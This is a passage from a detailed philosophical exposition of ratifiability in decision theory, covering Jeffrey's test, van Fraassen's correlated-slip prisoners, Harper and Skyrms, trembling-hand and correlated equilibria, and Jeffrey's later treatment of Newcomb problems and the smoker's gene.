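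When slips are correlated, it picks the wrong ones. Suppose Alma has decided to confess. The probability that Boris stays silent is about 0.001 if she carries out her decision and 0.9 if she slips, so whether she carries it out is strong evidence about what he does. The probability that they match changes much less, from 0.999 if she carries out her decision to 0.9 if she slips. If prisoners never slipped alone, it wouldn't change at all, and matching would meet the condition perfectly. To get the right division, we have to know that Alma can affect whether they match but can't affect what Boris does. A ratificationist can therefore answer van Fraassen, but only by assuming the distinction on which causal decision theory rests.

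### Harper's two kinds of supposition

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, calls an act ratifiable if no alternative has a higher causal utility when the agent evaluates them on the assumption that she chooses that act. According to Skyrms, this is equivalent to his own definition, given reasonable truth conditions for counterfactuals about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise.

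Harper's test uses two kinds of hypothetical reasoning. When Alma supposes that she confesses, she may reason backwards from her act to its likely causes, and from these to what Boris does. If she confesses, the two of them probably thought alike, so he confesses too. When she then considers staying silent instead, she must hold Boris's act fixed. Philosophers call a conditional that allows the backward step "backtracking", and Harper insists on a non-backtracking conditional for comparing acts.

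This distinction helps to locate the fault in Jeffrey's version. When Alma thinks, "If I had stayed silent after deciding to confess, there would have been gas, and Boris would have been silent too," she reasons backwards from her silence to its cause. Jeffrey meant all such reasoning to be finished once the decision was supposed, before the comparison began. But he valued the alternative by conditioning on it, so Alma could reason backwards again from the slip.

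*Confession of a causal decision theorist* describes a family of decision theories that differ only in how they suppose an act. Evidential decision theory supposes it by conditioning, and causal theories suppose it in other ways. A ratifiability test needs one supposition inside another, and conditioning can't supply both when the agent is sure to do what she decides. Once Alma has conditioned on confessing, silence has probability zero, so she can't condition on it, but she can still consider what silence would cause.

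Harper has a game in which this matters. The table shows the payoffs of the player who chooses the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 10 | 2 |

The player is certain that her opponent will play left if she plays top and right if she plays bottom, though her choice doesn't influence his. The evidential theorist prefers top, because it would give her 3 and bottom would give her 2. On Harper's definition top isn't ratifiable, because on the supposition that she plays top, her opponent plays left, and she would have got 10 by playing bottom. Bottom is ratifiable, since her opponent then plays right and top would have given her 0 instead of 2.

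She is certain that she will never receive the 10, yet top is rejected because of it. Harper defends counting the 10 by distinguishing her evidence about her opponent from the chances of his moves. She is certain because her choice is evidence about what he will play, but the chance that he plays left is the same whichever row she picks. Deleting the 10 from the table would be justified only if that chance depended on her choice. An evidential decision theorist is unlikely to accept this defense, but the definition works without slips.

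### Supposing an act or supposing a decision

Many later definitions use the word "chosen". *Back to ratificationism?* defines an option as ratifiable if it maximizes expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, has the agent suppose that she has irrevocably chosen the act. "Chosen" could refer to the decision or the performance, and the difference could matter for Alma, though not for an agent who never slips.

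Suppose she no longer cares about prison and only wants her answer to match Boris's, so a match is worth 1 and a mismatch 0. Her beliefs are the same as when she was 99.9 per cent likely to decide to confess. The prisoners decide independently, Boris is also 99.9 per cent likely to decide to confess, and a common push in each direction has probability 0.01. Confessing is plainly the sensible choice.

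If Alma supposes that she actually stays silent, she will attribute it to gas and give Boris a 91 per cent chance of being silent. Silence is then worth 0.91 and confessing 0.09, so silence is ratifiable by Skyrms's formula. If she supposes only that she decides to stay silent, she has no reason to suspect gas and still thinks Boris is about 99 per cent likely to confess. Silence is then worth 0.01 and confessing 0.99, so silence isn't ratifiable.

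Correlated slips can therefore still make a test that supposes acts give the wrong answer. They didn't do so in the Prisoner's Dilemma because confessing dominates there. Skyrms could set the difficulty aside because he treats acts as things the agent directly makes true, so an agent can't decide on an act and then fail to perform it.

For agents who may slip, it is safer to combine Jeffrey's supposition of a decision with Skyrms's way of valuing the alternatives:

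U(b | a\*) = Σ P(S | a\*) × Des(b & S).

Rabinowicz, who published a longer English version of his argument as "Ratificationism without Ratification" (1985), reaches these probabilities in a different way. He shows that if the decision screens off the performance, and the agent is sure she can't influence the states, one can drop b from Jeffrey's condition without changing anything. He offers this as a simplification for cases where screening off holds. In van Fraassen's case it doesn't, so dropping b changes the test.

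The change is an improvement if one shares Jeffrey's view of the dilemma. With the first set of figures, Boris is 99 per cent likely to confess given that Alma decides to confess. Confessing is then worth -3.96 to her and silence -9.91. Given that she decides to stay silent, confessing is worth -0.04 and silence -1.09. These are the values in Jeffrey's original story with a 99 per cent match. The formula requires only that each decision has a nonzero probability, so it also applies to a prisoner who can't slip.

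A trembling hand is not always a slip that the definition has to exclude. Joyce discusses an example from Andy Egan in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a king. A brain lesion tends to give people the nerve to shoot, but it also makes their hands tremble so that they miss. Killing the king is worth 10, missing him -10 and refraining 0. The lesion has a probability of 0.75 given that the agent shoots and 0.125 given that she doesn't. Supposing that she shoots, shooting is worth -5, so refraining is better. Supposing that she refrains, shooting would be worth 7.5, so neither act is ratifiable.

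Here the tremble spoils the result of the act, but the agent still does what she decided to do. Her choice doesn't affect whether she has the lesion, so the lesion belongs among the states, and evidence about it should affect the value of shooting.

### Is the test still needed?

Once the agent has identified the states she can't influence, she could skip the test and weight the outcomes by her present probabilities for those states. Skyrms therefore thinks maximizing causal expected utility is the simplest way to find the choiceworthy act, and that ratifiability is important mainly for the questions it raises about deliberation, self-knowledge and games.

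Alma's case supports him. Confessing is better by 1 + 5q whatever q is, so she learns nothing useful by first supposing one act and then the other. Sobel's filmgoer gives stronger support. With the beliefs assumed earlier, going for popcorn, the foolish act, is still ratifiable on Skyrms's definition, since going is worth 9 and staying -2.85. Staying, the sensible act, is now ratifiable too, because if he supposes that he stays, there is almost certainly no popcorn and going would be worth about -10.

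In such cases, Harper's rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest unconditional causal utility. With a 1 per cent chance of popcorn, staying has a utility of -0.03 and going has -9.8, so the man stays in his seat. Under the two-stage rule in Joyce's entry, which uses Jeffrey's desirabilities at the second stage, he would still go to the lobby. Harper's rule gives the right answer because it uses causal utility, which would have given the same answer without the ratifiability test.

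Harper nevertheless wants the test to come first, and sometimes it overrides causal utility. Rabinowicz describes two travellers trying to meet, each at a crossroads where they can go left, straight on or right. They meet if both go straight on or if one goes left and the other right. The road straight on has a high toll, and the left road is more comfortable. The table shows the values for one of the travellers.

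| | Other goes left | Other goes straight on | Other goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| **Straight on** | -0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| **Right** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The travellers are psychological twins who have nearly always chosen the same direction in the past, usually left. Suppose that, before deciding, one of them thinks the other has a 60 per cent chance of going left, a 20 per cent chance of going right and a 20 per cent chance of going straight on. Causal utility then favours going right, which is worth 0.6, over going left (0.3) and going straight on (-0.3).

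But if he decides to go right, his twin has probably gone right too, and he should have gone left. If he decides to go left, he should have gone right. Only going straight on is ratifiable. If the twins match 90 per cent of the time and he decides to go straight on, that road is worth 0.4, while left is worth at most 0.2 and right at most 0.1. This result doesn't depend on slips, since Rabinowicz assumes that decisions screen off performances.

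Harper puts the test first because an agent who commits himself to an unratifiable act gives himself evidence that the commitment is irrational. Rabinowicz replies that the traveller now believes his twin will go left and knows that his own choice can't change this. The traveller expects that deciding to go right would convince him, reasonably, that his twin was going right as well, but he now thinks this later belief would probably be false. Rabinowicz therefore asks why the traveller should base his choice on that later belief.

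Joyce takes a position between them. He accepts that an agent should evaluate acts by her current causal utilities, but thinks she should act on them only when they reflect all the relevant evidence available to her, including evidence about her own inclinations. In the shooting example, the lesion starts with a probability of 0.3 and shooting is worth 4. If she notices that she is now inclined to shoot, she has to raise the probability of the lesion, and the value of shooting falls. She may act once her beliefs have settled, which happens when the lesion has a probability of 0.5 and both acts are worth 0. On this view, the agent considers what her choice would be evidence of, but she doesn't apply a separate test.

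In 1985 Rabinowicz still thought that the stability of a choice, a property closely related to ratifiability, gave an agent some reason to make it. *Ratifiability and stability* (Rabinowicz 1988) instead holds that stability provides no reasons for or against an option.

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, reports that some philosophers have since turned to "graded ratifiability", looking for a theory that handles both Newcomb problems and unstable choices like the shooting example. Broadly, a graded test measures how well an act compares with its rivals, supposing the agent chooses it, whereas Jeffrey's test determines only whether the act is ratifiable.

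Grading alone wouldn't protect the test from van Fraassen's case. With Jeffrey's slip-based values and the first set of figures, confessing trails silence by 2.1 supposing Alma has decided to confess, and silence leads by 2.6 supposing she has decided on silence, so silence would get the better grade. If she instead holds Boris's probabilities fixed at what her decision indicates, confessing leads by 5.95 on the first supposition and silence trails by 1.05 on the second. Spencer's own objection doesn't involve slips. He argues that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always choose the option she knows to be best.

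## What follows when slips are independent, and when they are not?

Jeffrey's test goes wrong in van Fraassen's case because Alma's slip would be evidence about Boris. The short proof of Rabinowicz's general result about dominant acts also shows that when slips are independent, the test never approves an act that another act strictly dominates.

### The result for independent slips

Slips are independent if, for every state S and every act b that the agent might perform after deciding on a,

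P(S | b & a\*) = P(S | a\*).

Jeffrey's value for b then simplifies:

Des(b | a\*) = Σ P(S | b & a\*) × Des(b & S) = Σ P(S | a\*) × Des(b & S).

The last expression uses the same state probabilities for every act b. If the agent can't influence the states, the expression is also the causal expected utility of b, given that she has decided on a. So when slips are independent, Jeffrey's formula and the causal formula give the same numbers, and the same decisions are ratifiable under both.

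Now suppose that some act c strictly dominates a, which means that Des(c & S) is greater than Des(a & S) in every state. Subtracting one value from the other gives

Des(c | a\*) − Des(a | a\*) = Σ P(S | a\*) × [Des(c & S) − Des(a & S)].

Every bracket is positive and the probabilities add up to one, so the sum is positive. So c looks better to an agent who supposes that she has decided on a, which means that a is not ratifiable.

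The argument also covers acts that are dominated only by a random choice between other acts. Suppose there are two states and three acts. One risky act is worth 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, the other is worth 0 in the first and 10 in the second, and a safe act is worth 4 in both. Neither risky act dominates the safe one, but tossing a coin between them is worth 5 in either state. If the probabilities of the states are fixed, the expected values of the two risky acts average 5, so at least one is worth more than the safe act, which therefore isn't ratifiable. The safe act can be ratifiable if slips are correlated with the state. If slipping into either risky act would be a sign that the state is the one where that act is worth 0, both risky acts look nearly worthless after a decision to play safe.

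The proof uses both causal independence, meaning that the agent cannot influence the states, and statistical independence, meaning that her performance is no evidence about them once her decision is given. Joyce explains that the two often coincide, and that common causes are the exception. The gas leak is one such cause.

### Why independence is more than the test needs

Slips can be correlated without doing any harm. To see how much correlation matters, we can split the difference between the act Alma decided on, a, and an alternative, b, into two parts:

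- a causal part, Σ P(S | b & a\*) × [Des(a & S) − Des(b & S)]
- a news part, Σ [P(S | a & a\*) − P(S | b & a\*)] × Des(a & S)

The two parts add up to Des(a | a\*) − Des(b | a\*). The causal part is positive whenever a strictly dominates b. The news part is zero if slips are independent, and otherwise measures how much better or worse the news is when Alma does what she decided to do than when she slips.

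In the first set of figures for van Fraassen's case, Boris is 99.9 per cent likely to confess if Alma carries out her decision to confess, and 10 per cent likely if she slips and stays silent. The causal part is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, which favours confessing. The news part is (0.999 − 0.1) × (−4), or about −3.6, so confessing is worse than silence by about 2.1. If the correlation were weaker, the news part would be too small to outweigh the causal part, which is why confessing remained the only ratifiable decision as long as shared accidents caused fewer than a quarter of Alma's slips.

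Correlation between slips can even help Jeffrey. Suppose a guard takes bribes to silence one prisoner, but never both. If Alma decides to confess and then finds she can't speak, she can be more confident than before that Boris is talking. Her slip is evidence about him, so the slips aren't independent, but this evidence makes her silence look worse.

Independent slips don't guarantee that ratifiability gives good advice when no act dominates another. Sobel's filmgoer could ratify going for popcorn even when his slips were no evidence about the vendor's stock.

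### Shin's reconstruction

A 1991 paper by Shin brings the two theories into agreement in another way. It formalizes Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability, then derives the same structure more directly from a theory of counterfactual beliefs, which are beliefs about what would be the case if the agent did something other than what she actually does. For example, Alma expects to confess, but she may have a view about what Boris would be doing if she were silent. If she can simply have such a view, we no longer have to derive it from the probabilities of slips to apply the test.

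According to Shin, one consequence is that Bayesian and causal decision theory coincide under appropriate formalizations and "certain restrictions on beliefs". Some restriction is needed, since van Fraassen's prisoners would otherwise be a counterexample. Shin does not specify the restrictions in his abstract. Independent slips would be enough, by the proof above, and Shin cites Selten's article on trembling hands, but neither fact shows that he imposes independence. It would also be enough to restrict the counterfactual beliefs themselves, for example by requiring the belief that Boris would act the same way whatever Alma did.

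Shin's other paper on the subject, "Two Notions of Ratifiability and Equilibrium in Games", is in *Foundations of Decision Theory*, edited by Michael Bacharach and Susan Hurley. The collection also includes a chapter by Skyrms on deliberation and perfect equilibrium and one by Harper on ratifiability and refinements, which are stricter versions of equilibrium. Selten's is the best-known refinement.

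### Trembling hands in Selten's sense

An equilibrium point is also called a Nash equilibrium. Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, state Selten's test exactly. It starts from a "perturbed" game, where each player must give every act a positive minimum probability. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if equilibria of the perturbed games approach it for at least one way of shrinking the minimums to zero.

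Suppose Alma and Boris are now serving their sentences. A lawyer offers them a joint appeal that costs nothing and takes a year off each sentence, but the court will hear it only if both sign.

| | Boris signs | Boris refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alma signs** | 1 | 0 |
| **Alma refuses** | 0 | 0 |

Joint refusal is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by signing alone, but it isn't trembling-hand perfect. If there is any chance ε that Boris will sign by mistake, signing is worth ε to Alma and refusing is worth nothing. Joint signing is therefore the only perfect equilibrium.

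Refusing is weakly dominated here, because signing is never worse and is sometimes better. The trembles give every state a positive probability, so signing has the higher expected payoff. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, gives the general result that in finite two-player games, a Nash equilibrium is perfect if and only if neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. The equivalence fails with more players.

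In this example, Alma allows for a slip by Boris. Jeffrey asks her to suppose that she slips herself and to consider what that would be evidence of. Selten's players have no reason to do this, because each player's slips are independent of the others'. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner confesses as often as the perturbed game permits, because confessing dominates. In the limit, as the probability of a slip goes to zero, both confess.

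In games with several moves, a player may also have to guard against her own future slips. She might avoid a promising line of play because she could bungle a later step. Blume and Meier (2019) write in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that Selten's perfect equilibria never use weakly dominated strategies when players choose whole strategies at once, but can when the trembles occur move by move. In Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, from 1984, players allow only for their opponents' future trembles. Even in Selten's version, a player's own slip is a danger to her but not evidence about anyone else.

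### Aumann's correlated equilibrium

Players' acts can be strongly correlated even when no one slips. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea of a correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator randomly picks a combination of acts from a distribution that everyone knows, then privately recommends to each player her part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

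Suppose that two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, with these illustrative payoffs for either of them:

| | Other gives way | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 6 | 2 |
| **Go** | 7 | 0 |

The mediator picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both give way, only one driver goes, or only the other goes. If the mediator tells a driver to go, she knows the other has to give way, so going brings 7 and giving way would bring 6. If the mediator tells her to give way, the other driver is equally likely to be going or giving way, so giving way is worth 4 and going is worth 3.5. Both drivers do best to obey, and each can expect 5 on average. If they randomized independently, the only equilibrium would give them about 4.67.

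The recommendation is evidence about the other driver, much as Alma's decision is evidence about Boris. But when a driver considers disobeying, she doesn't revise that evidence. Let ρ(a, s) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to her and the combination s to everyone else. Her condition for obeying is

Σ ρ(a, s) × u(a, s) ≥ Σ ρ(a, s) × u(b, s) for every alternative b,

where u is her payoff and the sum runs over the combinations s. The same ρ(a, s) is on both sides. Dividing by the total probability that she gets the recommendation a turns these weights into the probabilities of s given a. This is Skyrms's definition of ratifiability, with the others' acts as the states.

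A mediator therefore can't persuade the prisoners to stay silent, however closely the recommendations match. Suppose the mediator always gives both prisoners the same advice. If Alma is told to stay silent, she knows Boris was told the same. If he obeys, she gets 0 by confessing and -1 by staying silent. The only correlated equilibrium of the dilemma is for both to confess.

### Skyrms's ratifiability lemma

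Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players will end up in a correlated equilibrium even without a mediator. Skyrms found that the argument relies on ratifiability, although Aumann did not isolate the concept and had no contact with the philosophical literature on it. Skyrms stated the part of the argument about a single decision-maker as a separate lemma.

The decision-maker is about to receive information, which might come from an experiment, from watching, or just from thinking. There are finitely many possible results, each with positive probability. She knows that she will update her beliefs on the result and then perform an act with the highest expected utility. She also knows which act she would choose after each result, including how she would break ties. The lemma is that she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act.

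The drivers can illustrate this. Suppose that one of them will watch how fast the other car approaches, and that she thinks three speeds equally likely:

| Speed observed | Chance that the other driver goes | Value of giving way | Value of going | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 2.4 | 0.7 | Give way |
| Medium | 40% | 4.4 | 4.2 | Give way |
| Slow | 10% | 5.6 | 6.3 | Go |

Before looking, she supposes that she will give way. This means supposing that the speed is fast or medium, so the chance that the other driver goes is 65 per cent. Averaged over those two speeds, giving way is worth 3.4 and going is worth 2.45. Giving way is better at each speed, so it must be better on average, and it is ratifiable. If she supposes that she will go, the speed must be slow, and going is ratifiable too.

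The proof works the same way in general. To suppose an act A is to suppose that one of the results leading to A has occurred. Given A, the expected utility of any act b is therefore

U(b | A) = Σ P(e | A) × U(b | e),

where e runs over the results that lead to A. For each of these results, A has at least as high a utility as b, since she would otherwise not have chosen it. The weights are the same for both acts, so U(A | A) is at least U(b | A). This holds for any act she might choose, and so she gives every unratifiable act a probability of zero.

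Skyrms remarks that these seemingly modest assumptions about self-knowledge have dramatic consequences. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act, so an agent who knows herself this well is already certain that she will take both. The desirability of taking one box is then undefined, so she cannot use the 1965 rule to compare the two acts. The like-minded prisoners are in the same position. Whatever Alma learns about Boris, confessing will have the higher expected utility, so she is certain from the start that she will confess.

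Sometimes no agent can satisfy the lemma's assumptions. If a mean demon predicts an agent's act in order to hurt her, she has no ratifiable act, so she can't have all the self-knowledge that the lemma requires. Skyrms shows that she can keep most of it if she doesn't know how she will break ties. She must then give the first act a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3. Both acts have an expected utility of about -33, so if she knows that she will maximize expected utility, she knows only that she will do one of them.

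The lemma also excludes slips, because it assumes that Alma is certain to perform the act she has chosen. Once gas can silence her, her silence has a positive probability although it isn't ratifiable on Skyrms's definition. Supposing that she is silent no longer means supposing only that she has learned something that made her choose silence. But we can repair the proof by having each result lead to a decision instead of an act. Supposing the decision then means supposing that one of the results leading to it has occurred, and the averaging works as before. She can be certain that she will make a decision that is ratifiable by the formula U(b | a\*), in which we suppose a decision and keep the resulting probabilities fixed. This is true even if her slips are strongly correlated with Boris's, since we never suppose in the proof that she has slipped.

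The lemma extends to games if each player treats the others' acts as the states, and it is common knowledge that everyone will maximize expected utility after receiving some private information. Each player is then certain to perform a ratifiable act, meaning that she would have no reason to switch if someone told her in advance which act it would be. Skyrms concludes that the players are in a subjectively correlated equilibrium, in which each may have her own probabilities. If they start with the same probabilities, they are in an objectively correlated equilibrium, which is Aumann's result. If they also know what they are going to do, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

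Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic Conflict*, argues that Bayesian rationality does not necessarily lead to correlated equilibrium in strategic games. Skyrms's proof clearly shows how much the players have to know about themselves, and Skyrms himself wanted careful examination of the assumption that a ratifiable act exists.

*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* also relies on self-knowledge, but its agents choose mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each act. It argues that once an agent knows itself well enough, its acts are no longer evidence about the other agent, so evidential and causal theorists both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The random draw acts like an independent slip. If a player's dice have no connection with anyone else's, then once she knows her strategy, the act the dice select is no evidence about the other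 player. Gas that affects both prisoners would break this condition, just as it breaks Jeffrey's.

### Mistakes that several players make together

Selten's independent trembles fit awkwardly with correlated equilibrium, where players already receive their advice from a common source. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (Huang, Kline and Man, 2025) reviews the attempts to combine the two ideas and adds a new one.

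Roger Myerson made the earliest attempt in 1986. In his acceptable correlated equilibrium, any group of players may make mistakes together, but a mistake by a larger group must be infinitely less likely than one by a smaller group. Van Fraassen's example breaks this rule because the gas silences both prisoners more often than a stroke silences Alma alone.

Myerson's rule would also have saved Jeffrey's test. Suppose that Alma slips alone with probability 0.0001 and that both slip together with probability 0.000001. A joint slip is then a hundred times as likely as if they slipped independently with probability 0.0001 each. But if Alma finds that she has slipped, the chance that Boris has slipped too is only about 1 per cent. Silence after a decision to confess is therefore worth about -9.9, so confessing easily passes the test. As slips become rarer, the chance that Boris shares Alma's slip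 goes to zero under Myerson's rule but stays the same in van Fraassen's case.

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens criticized Myerson's concept in 1996. They argued that because his players don't learn of their own trembles, they can form beliefs about other people's mistakes that are inconsistent with the information available to them. When mistakes tend to occur together, knowing whether you have made one tells you something about whether others have. Dhillon and Mertens returned to independent mistakes. They add the mediator's message to the game as an opening move and apply Selten's test to the enlarged game. Marchesi and Gatti later applied the same approach to games with several moves, again with independent mistakes.

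Independence can fail when a player has two copies of the same act with identical payoffs, because the mediator can use the choice of copy to send extra information. The players' mistakes may depend on the message, so the mediator can correlate the mistakes by correlating the messages. Huang and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Shurojit Chatterji and Srihari Govindan that duplicating acts in this way recovers every equilibrium Dhillon and Mertens allowed with more general messages.

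Huang and colleagues instead let the mediator make the mistakes. They consider a sequence of distributions that approach the intended one, each giving every combination of recommendations a positive probability. The intended distribution is a correlated perfect equilibrium if there is such a sequence in which, at every step, each player does best to follow any recommendation that has positive probability under the intended distribution. Because the errors have a single source, all the players have the same beliefs about them. If players tremble independently, two of them can explain the same surprising event differently, each supposing that the other has slipped.

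A single faulty message system can also mislead several players at once more often than it misleads only one, which Myerson's rule forbids. This matters in a three-player game that Huang and colleagues take from Myerson. Players 1 and 2 each choose x, y or z, and player 3 has two acts. If player 3 does what the mediator intends, players 1 and 2 get 3 each whatever they do, so their choices matter only if player 3 receives the wrong recommendation. The mediator means to recommend y to both of them. The table gives player 2's payoffs in the cases where player 3 has received the wrong recommendation and player 2 has been told y. The weights are the relative probabilities of those cases in the paper's example.

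| Recommendation to player 1 | Weight | Player 2 plays x | Player 2 plays y | Player 2 plays z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y (as intended) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| z | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | 21 | 21 | 9 |

Playing y ties for best, so player 2 has no reason to disobey. A similar calculation shows the same for player 1, and player 3 does better with the intended act. The combination is therefore a correlated perfect equilibrium. This result depends on the 7 in the table, which applies when the mediator has misinformed players 1 and 3 together. If errors affecting player 3 alone were far more common, the middle row would determine player 2's best choice, and player 2 would switch to z. Under Myerson's rule, the combination isn't an equilibrium.

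### One belief for every act

Correlated mistakes can thus decide which of several undominated acts is best. They can't do the same for a strictly dominated act, because the condition for following a recommendation has the same form as Aumann's:

Σ ρₖ(a, s) × u(a, s) ≥ Σ ρₖ(a, s) × u(b, s),

where ρₖ is one of the distributions that include errors. A player who hears a estimates what the others will do, allowing for any mistake that may have affected all of them. She then uses this one estimate to evaluate every act. If b strictly dominates a, the right side is larger whatever the estimate, so the mediator can't intend to recommend a in any equilibrium. Huang and colleagues prove the stronger result that even weakly dominated acts have probability zero. In the joint appeal, for instance, a prisoner whom the mediator advises to refuse must allow some chance that Boris has received the opposite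 advice, and so she does better to sign.

Van Fraassen's figures show how much depends on keeping the estimate fixed. Suppose that a mediator means to tell both prisoners to confess, but errors can change the instructions. The probability is 0.009 that both are told to stay silent, and 0.001 for each prisoner that only that one is. The gas and the lone slips had these same probabilities before.

| Comparison | Value of silence | Value of confessing |
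|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's test, after a decision to confess | -1.9 | -4.0 |
| Alma hears "stay silent" from the mediator | -1.9 | -0.4 |
| Alma hears "confess" from the mediator | -10.0 | -4.0 |

When Alma hears that she should stay silent, she concludes that there has probably been an error and that Boris is 90 per cent likely to have heard the same. Silence is worth -1.9, as it was when she blamed the gas. But because Boris is still 90 per cent likely to be silent if she confesses, confessing is worth -0.4, instead of the -4.0 in Jeffrey's test.

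The mediator's mistake happens before Alma chooses, and she has seen the message by then. If nothing can interfere with her afterwards, her act gives her no evidence about Boris's act beyond what the message already gave her. The message screens off her act from his, as Jeffrey had hoped a decision would, so an evidential theorist can accept the comparison too.

Mistakes by the players themselves come later, like the gas. Dhillon and Mertens handle them by having each player evaluate her acts on the condition that she herself has not trembled. When Alma evaluates silence this way, she assumes she has chosen it, so she can't count the gas in its favour.

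Game theorists build this way of comparing acts into the definition of equilibrium rather than deriving it from the players' probabilities, and other definitions are possible. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, proposes equilibria that allow a kind of dependence between the players' acts that Aumann's don't. In the best of these for both prisoners, both stay silent. No definition that holds Alma's estimate of Boris fixed could allow that, since confessing dominates. Spohn acknowledges that his equilibria seem to contradict our causal preconceptions, and he defends them by analysing the causal structure of decisions.

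## What did Jeffrey himself conclude?

Jeffrey relied on ratifiability in 1981 but no longer fully trusted it by 1983. In the preface to the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he wrote that the test gives the right solution in many "(alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases. Sobel believes Jeffrey added the words in brackets at the last minute. The book therefore both explains the test and includes van Fraassen's example against it.

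In a note to his later chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey says that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases" and cites the page with van Fraassen's example. But he did not abandon the idea at once. He adds that he recast it in papers of 1988 and 1993, where he still treated Newcomb problems as decisions.

In *Decision*, Jeffrey denies that Newcomb problems are decisions. Skyrms (1990) says that examples like Newcomb's had convinced Jeffrey that the most choiceworthy act doesn't always have the highest desirability. The examples can't show this if nobody in them is making a decision. Jeffrey accordingly says that desirability adequately measures an act's merit once one excludes Newcomb problems as "bogus". After three decades, he had returned to his 1965 rule, but with these problems excluded.

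Jeffrey's last book (Fitelson 2005), *Subjective Probability*, appeared in 2004. In it, he put Newcomb problems among the supplements to a chapter called "Choosing".

### What stays fixed in a real decision

A correlation doesn't show which of two things is the cause. If studying makes passing more likely, then passing also makes it more likely that the student studied. Jeffrey, like the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, looked instead at how a person's probabilities change over time.

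The student in the first section gave himself a 90 per cent chance of passing if he studied and 40 per cent if he didn't. Suppose he starts out undecided and then makes up his mind to study.

| Chance that he studies | Chance of passing if he studies | Chance of passing if he doesn't | Chance that he studied, if he passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| 99% | 90% | 40% | 99.6% |

The probabilities of the student passing given his acts stay fixed while the probabilities of the acts change. Jeffrey calls this "rigidity" and takes it to show that the student regards studying as promoting a pass, and not the other way round. This let Jeffrey represent a judgment about causes without using a causal term in the theory.

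It also gave him a criterion for what counts as a decision. An agent faces a decision if she expects her probabilities for the states to change during deliberation only because her probabilities for her acts change.

Jeffrey argues that Newcomb problems give the agent too much information to meet this criterion. Let C and S be Alma's confessing and staying silent, and let B mean that Boris confesses. Then

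P(C) / P(S) = [P(C | B) × P(B | S)] / [P(S | B) × P(B | C)].

Suppose each prisoner is 90 per cent likely to confess if the other confesses, and 10 per cent likely to confess if the other stays silent. The right side is then (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 1, so Alma has to be exactly 50 per cent likely to confess. If she makes up her mind, at least one of the four conditional probabilities must change.

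This doesn't yet show that the probabilities given her acts are the ones that change. One could specify only those two in the prisoners' story, as we did for the student, and let the other two vary. Jeffrey needs a reason to think Alma's case is different, and he finds it in the hidden state behind the correlation.

### The smoker's gene

Jeffrey's most realistic example comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Smoking would then be a sign of cancer without causing it.

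Jeffrey gives figures for a smoker who believes this. People with the bad version of the gene have a 90 per cent chance of continuing to smoke and a 20 per cent chance of cancer. For people with the good version, the chances are 50 per cent and 1 per cent. The smoker thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he has the bad version. Together, these figures make cancer 9.3 per cent likely if he continues and 2.5 per cent likely if he quits.

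The following values reproduce the differences in desirability that Jeffrey reports: 100 for smoking without cancer, 95 for quitting without cancer, 1 for smoking with cancer and 0 for quitting with cancer. Quitting is better by 1.8 while the smoker is unsure which version of the gene he has. Continuing to smoke would be better by 4.2 if he knew he had the bad version, and by about 5 if he knew he had the good one.

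The probabilities given the gene stay fixed here, while the probabilities of cancer given each of the smoker's acts move together, either to 20 per cent or to 1 per cent. His chance of continuing to smoke has to stay between 50 and 90 per cent, so he can't settle on either act. Jeffrey concludes that the gene has already committed the smoker to one of two gambles, and that he is trying to discover how his mind "is already made up".

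Jeffrey still thinks the smoker would be foolish to quit. He shares the causal theorist's preference for continuing, but doesn't think the smoker has a decision to make.

### The urn

For Newcomb's original puzzle, Jeffrey imagines an urn of tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. The agent's draw determines how many boxes she takes. The predictor draws independently from the same urn and leaves the opaque box empty if he gets a "2". Neither draw influences the other, but each is evidence about the urn, and so about the other draw.

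Let x be the share of tickets marked "2". At first the agent thinks every value of x is equally likely. As she deliberates, her opinion shifts towards one end of the range. A probability density of (t + 1)xᵗ, where t measures time, gives Jeffrey's results for a shift towards "2". She would reach the same opinion from the same starting point if she saw t tickets in a row marked "2".

The probability that she draws a "2" is the average of x. The probability that both draws are "2" is the average of x². From these we get:

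- P(she takes both boxes) = (t + 1)/(t + 2)
- P(the opaque box is empty | she takes both) = (t + 2)/(t + 3)
- P(the opaque box is empty | she takes one) = (t + 1)/(t + 3)

Taking both boxes therefore raises the probability of an empty box by 1/(t + 3), which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

| t | Chance that she takes both | Box empty if she takes both | Box empty if she takes one | Value of taking both | Value of taking one |
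|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | $334,333 | $666,667 |
| 98 | 99% | 99.0% | 98.0% | $10,901 | $19,802 |
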